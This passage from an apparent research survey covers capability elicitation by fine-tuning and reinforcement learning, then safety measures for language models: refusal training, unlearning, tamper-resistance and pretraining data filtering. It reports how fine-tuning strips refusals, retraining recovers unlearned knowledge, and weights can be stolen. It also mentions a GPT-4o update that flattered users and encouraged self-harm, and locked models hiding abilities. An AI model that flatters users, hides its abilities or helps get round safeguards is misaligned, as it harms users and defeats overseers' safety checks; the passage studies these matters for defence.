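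Model size is probably a proxy for having the necessary component skills. Qwen1.5, with 32 billion weights, gained far less from LIMO's solutions than Qwen2.5 did, while a specialised model with 1.5 billion weights improved greatly after training on one problem. The smaller model learned from its own solutions, so it didn't have to imitate a style too demanding for it.

### Seeing an ability before it appears

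Earlier work used fine-tuning to predict what stronger models would be able to do. On some tests, weak models given a few examples in the prompt do no better than chance, and scores start to rise only in models above a certain strength, a pattern researchers call emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured it on partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3 to 13 billion weights. After fine-tuning on the task, scores began to rise in weaker models than they had with prompting, and with more training examples they began to rise in even weaker ones.

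They turned this into a prediction by fitting a formula to the fine-tuned scores:

$$\text{score} = A\max\big(E(D) - L,\,0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, which is lower for stronger models, and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $B$ is roughly the score from guessing, and $E(D)$ is the loss below which the score begins to rise. Suppose the fit gives an $E(D)$ of 2.24 for 7,500 examples and 2.07 for 500. Setting $D$ to 5, to represent the handful of examples in a prompt, might then give 1.80. This would predict that a model needs a pretraining loss below 1.80 to start scoring above guessing without fine-tuning.

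On four standard tests, the predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases they worked using only models trained with a quarter of the computing needed for emergence. Right-or-wrong scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but on two of the tests Snell and colleagues still saw the jump when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

Their smallest useful training sets often had a few hundred examples and others had thousands, so some of the early improvement may have come from teaching the models something new rather than unlocking an ability they already had. The later reasoning experiments also suggest that training on a very small set can fail to reveal an ability that is about to appear. Training the 7-billion-weight Qwen on the 29 traces gave little or no sign of how much they would help the 32-billion-weight one, and He and colleagues' models got worse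 at first.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions can always bring in something from outside. In reinforcement learning the model practises on its own attempts, which raises the question of whether it ever learns to solve problems it could not solve before. Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Testers usually draw $n$ attempts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ of them picked at random would include a success:

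$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. The testers then average over problems.

Training can improve a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. If training raises that chance to 80% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three, pass@1 rises from 5% to 56%, but pass@100 drops from over 99% to 70%.

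Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has and can narrow the range of problems it can solve. In their experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions did add new reasoning patterns.

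Lucky guesses are a serious worry with so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it answered, and to five of six AIME24 problems, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

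The usual training algorithm helps explain the result. For each problem it samples a group of attempts and compares every reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the model shifts towards the successful solutions. If all 8 fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems beyond a model's reach are therefore the ones that contribute nothing to its training.

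Critics replied that longer or better-designed training can get past this barrier. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites an experiment called ProRL, which extended what a model could do on letter puzzles it had been bad at. The paper adds a cleaner case from a family of synthetic programming puzzles, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, it solved all of them. The stages matter because a model rewarded only for complete solutions would have had almost nothing to learn from.

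That is hard to describe as making an existing answer more likely, unless every answer with a probability above zero counts as existing. A pass@k test sets a stricter threshold, because a model needs a success probability of very roughly one in $k$ to have a good chance of passing. A success that rare has a surprise of $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 8 bits for 256 attempts and 10 for 1,024. The dispute is therefore partly about how improbable an answer can be before it no longer counts as something the model could already do.

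*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports each side. One experiment looked at 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved every one at least once, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. Short training had mostly taught it the required answer format. But another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when marking ignored format, so longer training also improved its reasoning somewhat.

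Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, using solutions from a stronger model. These few examples were enough to extend what the model could solve, but they came from a stronger model, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues had reported.

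If reinforcement learning only favours answers that are already likely, a different way of favouring them should work as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tests this on a model without reinforcement learning, using a sampling method that makes likely answers even more likely. For example, raising probabilities to the fourth power turns 2-to-1 odds between two solutions into 16-to-1 odds. The reported results nearly matched those of reinforcement learning on MATH500.

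Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a much smaller gain. Their sampling runs raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. The sampling runs gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems.

They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain with no other changes.

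The answers average about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is still about 250 tokens, and an expert who overrules a novice on 4% of decisions may be supplying most of the expertise. The experiment shows that the improvement comes from a small share of choices, but not whether the ability to make those choices is new. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described the question as open. I think most of the improvement from ordinary short runs comes from elicitation, but a model that goes from no successes in 128 attempts to solving everything has probably learned something.

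### Facts and procedures that the model lacks

Fine-tuning works differently for new facts than for reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it did not. It learned the new facts much more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more often it gave false answers to other questions. The false answers likely arise because training a model to state things it has no basis for encourages it to do the same elsewhere. Later work on medical identifiers, described above, suggests that a fact can be partly new to a model, since a weak link left over from pretraining may speed up learning.

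A skill made up of many unrelated facts needs a training set that covers them, as in the coupon collector's problem. If each example shows one of 5,000 facts at random, covering 90% of them takes around 11,500 examples, even if the model learns each fact from a single example.

A procedure is different because a short description can contain all of it. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of procedures, without examples of the code being run, then tested whether the models could carry them out. In one comparison, a single piece of code taught Qwen3-14B an algorithm about as well as 100 worked examples did. Some of the test procedures were ciphers invented for the study, which the model is unlikely to have seen before.

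This is teaching, even though it takes only one example, because the code supplies the whole method. Besides that example, the models needed preparatory training on other procedures, with both code and worked examples, to learn how descriptions relate to behaviour. Even then, they carried out the new procedures less reliably than when Cook and colleagues put the code in the prompt.

### Remembered questions and weak baselines

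A model may also improve on a test because it saw the questions in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues removed any fine-tuning example that shared a run of eight words or word pieces with their test questions, but nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen's pretraining data. The AIME24 problems were public for months before Qwen2.5's release in September 2024. Fine-tuning could therefore help the model recall solutions as well as work them out.

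Newer tests suggest that memorization is not the whole explanation. The 2025 AIME took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wang and colleagues trained that model on 1,209 problems and slightly more than doubled its scores, from 12.1% to 25.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 6.7% to 14.6% on the 2025 AIME. Training on just one problem raised the 2025 score to 10.8%. Ye and colleagues' training raised their model's score from 27.3% to 75.4% on a 2024 school competition in Chinese, a language absent from their training set.

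Weak baselines are a bigger problem for the most striking claims. Training on any one of several problems from Wang and colleagues raised the MATH500 score to about 64%, 28 points above where it started, but training with no reward raised it to 63.4%. Zhang and colleagues' opening word also cuts the advantage of reinforcement learning on AIME, from 9.3 points to 6.1. A fair test of fine-tuning would use the best prompt anyone can find as the baseline, mark answers without regard to format, and include a control that trains the model without useful information.

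| Task | Examples needed | What the evidence points to |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting indirect answers, ordering events in time | About 50 for most of the gain | Elicitation, partly of the answer format |
| Competition mathematics, recent models with 32 billion weights | 29 to 1,000 long solutions | Mainly elicitation, though long solutions can also teach |
| Competition mathematics, general models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights | More than 29 long solutions | Necessary parts missing or unreliable |
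| Mathematics by reinforcement learning, small specialised Qwen model | One problem, with over a million attempts | Elicitation, much of it fixing faulty output |
| Competitive programming, small models | Enough to get past an initial drop in performance | Teaching |
| Synthetic programming puzzles never solved in 128 attempts | 742 puzzles, with staged reinforcement learning | Probably teaching |
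| Using zero in arithmetic, tiny networks | Tens to hundreds | Teaching that builds on related skills |
| A new procedure, such as an invented cipher | One full description after preparatory training, or up to about 100 worked examples | Teaching |
| Unrelated new facts | At least one for every fact, usually repeated | Teaching |

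## Hidden, removed or never learned: what safety measures leave in the weights

Developers who want to keep a model from helping with dangerous work can train it to refuse, try to delete the knowledge from the finished model, or filter the relevant text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The amount of training needed to bring an ability back is evidence of what a safety measure did to it. If a few examples restore the ability, the measure only hid it. If restoring it takes as much data as teaching it to a model that never had it, the ability was gone.

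### Refusal

Refusal training changes whether a model answers a request but leaves the model's knowledge largely intact. A small amount of fine-tuning undoes this training. The bit-counting argument predicts this, because the model can already both answer and decline, and choosing between two existing behaviours takes as little as one bit.

Jain and colleagues found signs of this inside their small models. After fine-tuning changed a model's answers, they trained a probe, a very simple classifier applied to the network's internal state, that could still recover the answers the pretrained model would have given. They warned that people could accidentally remove a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something unrelated.

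At least one developer of open-weight models, the Chinese company Z.AI, now says much the same in a framework written with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) lists the deliberate removal of safeguards among the risks of releasing weights, and their erosion during harmless fine-tuning as a separate risk.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals withstand tampering in 21 open-weight models with at most 8 billion weights, some of which had extra defences. They modified each model in nine ways, and an automatic grader scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly each version complied with harmful requests. They counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a general knowledge test. All 21 models had at least one such version with a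 harmfulness score above 0.74. Early trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

The 10% limit is there because a model that complies with harmful requests may still be incompetent. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and maximized one Qwen model's harmfulness score, its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state might answer any request but provide little useful help. Even with the limit, the grader rewarded detailed and convincing answers, whether or not they were correct. The scores therefore show that the models had stopped refusing, but they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models' knowledge was.

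### Unlearning and the retraining test

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. One method, called gradient difference, runs ordinary training backwards on the text that the model should forget, while training normally on text that it should keep:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ protects the rest of the model's knowledge more strongly. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal states whenever it processes text about the unwanted subject. After either treatment, the model does badly on questions about that subject, which could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it is still there but unused.

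Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) If an unlearning method has removed this fact, then a model from a world where the answer was 1949 should end up with the same weights, apart from random differences in training. In symbols,

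$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $I$ the amount of information that the weights carry about the answer.

Nobody can rerun pretraining with a different history, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that works on one model:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
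2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The retraining data contains nothing about the remaining facts, so if the model can answer questions about them after retraining, the answers must already have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using twentieth-century events, general knowledge questions from unrelated subjects, and questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. They measured the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on those 157 facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried.

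The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options already gets 25% right. If the original model scored 65% and the unlearned model scored 57.2% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

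They checked the test with invented birthdays for invented people. After retraining on some of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before gave at most 31.2% of the rest correctly, so retraining alone does not produce correct answers. They also taught a model the birthdays, then trained it to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before retraining and 83% after.

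In one exception, a model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning before it went through ordinary unlearning, and two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which makes them easier to erase. An unlearning method may therefore look effective on facts that experimenters have just taught the model but fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind developers want to remove.

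Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method might hide each fact separately, and retraining on some facts would then not expose the rest. The test also works better for facts than for skills. Examples of programming teach programming in general, so retraining a model on part of the skill may also teach it some of the rest.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. Casper and colleagues report that these safeguards perform much worse in outside tests than their inventors claim. The inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In outside tests, the best methods have lasted for several hundred training steps, and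 leading unlearning and safety-training methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. One possible reason for the gap is that each method prepares a model for only a narrow range of modifications. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these defences to three models each, and none withstood the full set of modifications while keeping the model useful. Four of the seven made almost no difference on two of the models, where the average harmfulness score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. A method called TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The version of TAR released by its inventors did better, and its worst score was 0.12 below the undefended model's. But even before any tampering, it answered only about 18% of the general knowledge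 questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

Some carefully tuned defences helped against a weakened attack, in the best case lowering the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. They may be worth having against accidents and low-effort attacks. However, all these defences aimed to preserve refusals, so the results do not show how a model without the dangerous knowledge would fare.

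### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

In 2024 Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and pretrain again, because the datasets are so large. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this at a modest scale in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them they first removed biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons.

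The filter first searched every document for terms from a specialist list, and more than 90% of documents passed. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% to 9% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the usual test, which has four options per question. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

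The filtered models also resisted further training on text from the field that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

A second comparison reveals more about what was in the weights. Some of the unfiltered models had gone through circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned these models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject, the protection quickly failed, while the same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is a purer form of the retraining test because the text taught the models almost nothing about the subject, so any knowledge that came back must have been there already.

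O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that had no training as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. A better attack might have succeeded where theirs failed. The scores also measure more than knowledge. When the researchers trained models on false documents about the subject to suppress the knowledge further, the filtered models' scores often rose. Since false documents should not teach correct answers, the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting clues in the questions.

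Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered well when it could read the relevant abstract, because it could still read and reason about facts it hadn't learned. Adding circuit-breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

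O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the text is easy to find, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact in a single abstract. Casper and colleagues suggest it may not hold for larger tasks, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field on the web, and a model that knows a field may have a similar advantage. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

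### Where filtering did little

Filtering has had much less effect elsewhere. Casper and colleagues summarise studies in which it did not lastingly prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and one in which it did little for a niche scientific topic. They conclude that the effects of filtering last longer when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it removes a simple propensity or a narrow topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

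O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better against technical knowledge than against propensities because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. Removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity needs no precise knowledge. To write an insult, a model needs only everyday vocabulary and a rough idea of what hurts people, and it can learn both from novels, news and advice columns that no filter would remove. A model trained without insults would therefore still know enough to write them, and a few examples could be enough to make it do so. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered models.

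Filtering out a niche topic probably fails for a related reason. If the rest of the field stays in the data, the model lacks only a few facts and may be able to infer some of them. It can also learn a surprising amount from scattered examples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents with only occasional snippets of French, and that users could still get basic French out of it. Filtering out a whole field also removes the background knowledge, which leaves the model less to build on.

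The pattern rests on a handful of studies with different filters and models. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien led both *Deep Ignorance* and the survey that describes the pattern, so the survey is not an independent check. Filtering also seemed ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which fits the pattern badly because the target was technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues think this suggests that the details of the filter matter, but such cases are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it.

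### Knowledge that harmful and useful work share

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. People who repair security flaws need to understand how an attacker would exploit them, and people who develop vaccines need to understand viruses. Filtering out such knowledge makes the model less useful to both groups, but leaving it in means the filter offers little protection. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents, and Casper and colleagues list as an open problem how to filter out harmful abilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive hacking.

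Rathi and Radford reply that much of the damage comes from removing whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep out medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for a dangerous field, while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled every token in the training data as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, they were replaced with a blank marker. The model could then learn from an article on growing vegetables in water without being trained to predict its passing remark about food poisoning.

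For the same loss of medical ability, models filtered by token kept more of their biology ability than models filtered by document. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly lower than normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

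Classifiers make mistakes, and a large model might learn a lot from the few passages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors weaken a filter. They could make up for a poor classifier by setting it to flag more text, and this still worked well with enough pretraining, but it also removed more harmless material.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, models trained with the blank marker refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think that a filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether something is toxic. But their filtered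 models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and forbid the other.

A filtered model can use facts supplied in its prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could connect the model to a specialist database only for trusted users. If the weights are open, the company can't restrict access this way, because anyone who has the documents can supply them to the model.

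I think these replies address imprecise classification better than they address knowledge that harmful and harmless uses share. Medicine and biology overlap, but their vocabularies are largely different, and a classifier can learn to separate them. But finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Labelling tokens can't separate those two uses, so a developer who filters out the skill also makes the model worse at defence.

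### What it costs to teach a filtered model

Filtering pretraining data keeps knowledge out of a model, but the model can still learn it later. Anyone with the weights and the missing text can, in principle, teach the model what it would have learned in pretraining. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make this burdensome.

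Fine-tuning on some hidden facts can restore others, but a model that never learned a field of unrelated facts has to be taught every one. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining on 628 facts brought back most of 157 others, and it might have brought back thousands more without additional training data. If the model had never learned any of these facts, the same training would have taught it at most the 628.

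It is unclear how large an obstacle this is. The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, and each run took around 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues say that this is not much, and that someone who can fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can almost certainly do it for thousands. They expect good data to be the bottleneck. The stand-in datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But they add that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such data relates to its effect on a model.

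Estimates of how much filtering adds also vary. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model filtered with the blank marker needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, but a model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered by document, reported a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added after pretraining. They used a harsher filter, compared it with different safeguards, and measured answers to questions instead of text prediction. Any of these could account for the difference.

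In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the retraining needed to undo filtering took a smaller fraction of pretraining compute for larger models. Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning, and the gap grew with model size. If both trends continue in much larger models, filtering will remain the more durable measure, but undoing it will take a shrinking fraction of the compute used to build the model. Only one person has to do the retraining, because, as Concordia AI and Z.AI note, people can share a modified model just as they can the original.

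## The argument from cheap elicitation to worst-case risk

A developer who publishes a model's weights also hands over every model that other people can make from them. Most of these will be no worse than the original, but a few may be far more dangerous. *Worst-case risk* is the harm possible with the most dangerous version that a given attacker could afford to make. In symbols,

$$R_{\text{worst}}(w,a) = \max_{w' \in M(w,a)} H(w',a), \qquad R_{\text{released}}(w,a) = H(w,a)$$

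Here $w$ stands for the released weights and $a$ for an attacker with a given budget, data and skill. $M(w,a)$ is the set of model versions this attacker could use, and $H$ is the harm the attacker could do with a version. The set includes the unmodified released model, so worst-case risk is never lower than that model's risk.

The budget has to include finding a dangerous version as well as writing it down. Anybody can type the 26 bytes that improved Qwen's mathematics, but Morris and colleagues needed about 90,000 attempts at problems to find them. Once somebody publishes such an update, everyone else can get it for free, so $M(w,a)$ grows even for people with no money or skill.

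Developers can't observe the harm in advance, so they use test scores as a rough substitute. Suppose a developer won't release any model that scores 60 or more on a test of some dangerous ability. The table gives invented scores for two models.

| Version tested | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 5 | 25 |
| Without refusals | 35 | 28 |
| Best version for $1,000 and a few good examples | 70 | 33 |
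| Best version for $1 million and expert data | 78 | 48 |

Model A refuses almost everything, so it passes the test on the released version and looks safer than Model B. It fails the worst-case test, because an attacker with $1,000 and a few good examples can raise its score to 70. Model B's score stays below 60 even against the attacker with the largest budget, perhaps because it never learned the subject.

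A worst-case score means little without a description of the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) assumes an attacker who can collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, distinguishes four groups: ordinary users who run what they can download, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. An open release makes the model available to all four groups at once.

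The case for basing decisions on worst-case risk has four steps:

1. Attackers may obtain the weights, because the developer publishes them or because somebody steals them.
2. With the weights, attackers can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it.
3. Some of the model's dangerous abilities may be latent, and latent abilities are cheap to bring out.
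4. Decisions about releasing and securing the model should therefore rest on the best retrained version that an attacker could afford.

This conclusion is about which version of a model to assess. It leaves open how much risk to accept, so someone could agree with it and still favour releasing a model whose worst case is bad, if the harm were unlikely enough or the benefits large enough.

### How hard it is to steal the weights

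The first step is true by definition for an open-weight model. When a company keeps the weights private, the main objection is that they are hard to steal, because a leading model's weights take up terabytes and most employees never need to copy them.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND examined how hard it would be to steal a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to attack, from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins, and found real-world examples of the vast majority. They then defined five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop.

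| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
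| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

Large weights are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte takes about 12 days, and somebody may notice in that time. But RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether they would interfere with legitimate use. They disagreed even more about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

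RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak required a sophisticated break-in. Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These cases don't show that a well-defended model is easy to steal. But a short list of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

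AI may also be making attackers more capable. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, three security researchers used Anthropic's Claude in late July 2026 to get into some OpenAI users' accounts through the company's community forum. One model found a flaw in the forum's software but couldn't exploit it. Anthropic released a stronger model that night, and the researchers got in the next day. Some of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees and were connected to internal email.

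The researchers were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, and CBS News does not report that they reached any weights. One of them estimated that the attack would have taken him two to three months without AI, whereas the team needed less than three days. His estimate illustrates Nevo's worry in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A company could then become easier to steal from even if its defences stayed the same.

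The law firm Wiley reports in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST, the American standards agency, has published a draft on securing AI data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies and chip suppliers, who are working on a roadmap and standard for SL5. These efforts won't protect model weights until companies implement the measures, and RAND expects some of the measures to take years, partly because companies would have to rethink how they build data centres.

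A company doesn't have to treat theft as certain for the worst case to matter. If $q$ is the chance that an attacker gets the weights and $R_{\text{served}}$ is the risk while the company runs the model with all its protections, the expected risk is roughly

$$R = q\,R_{\text{worst}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{served}}$$

If the worst case were 1,000 units of harm, the served model's risk were 1 unit, and the chance of theft, $q$, were 2%, the expected harm would be about 21 units, 20 of them from theft. Theft would remain the larger part until $q$ fell to about 0.1%. A company that has tested only the served version doesn't know how bad the worst case is, so it can't judge how much security the model needs. For an open release, $q$ is 1, so the expected harm is the full 1,000 units.

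### What the developer can no longer do

A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter prompts and answers, close suspicious accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Filters published alongside open weights are useful to people who want them, but other users can leave them out.

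One objection is that open weights matter less because hosted models are not secure either. Users trick hosted models into answering forbidden questions, and customers can override the safeguards by fine-tuning through the provider's service. Very large open-weight models are also harder to misuse. Concordia AI and Z.AI expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

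Both points are true, but a provider that discovers abuse of a hosted model can block the account and fix the weakness. It has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine. The need for computing power stops some attackers, but others can rent it, and one attacker can fine-tune a model and share it with the rest. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image generators have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

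Some oversight is still possible after an open release. Websites that host models can remove dangerous versions, making those versions harder to find. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest monitoring the public versions and looking at how people abuse comparable hosted models, which may reveal what others are doing with downloaded ones. They acknowledge that these indirect signals miss much of the use, and an attacker who downloads a model and keeps the modified version private would produce no such signals.

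### From a latent ability to actual harm

Nearly all the evidence in earlier sections that a few examples can elicit latent capabilities comes from harmless tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming. An attacker may have no good examples of the dangerous task. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on a weak model's answers left much of the ability hidden, and reinforcement learning failed when the locked model produced nothing worth rewarding.

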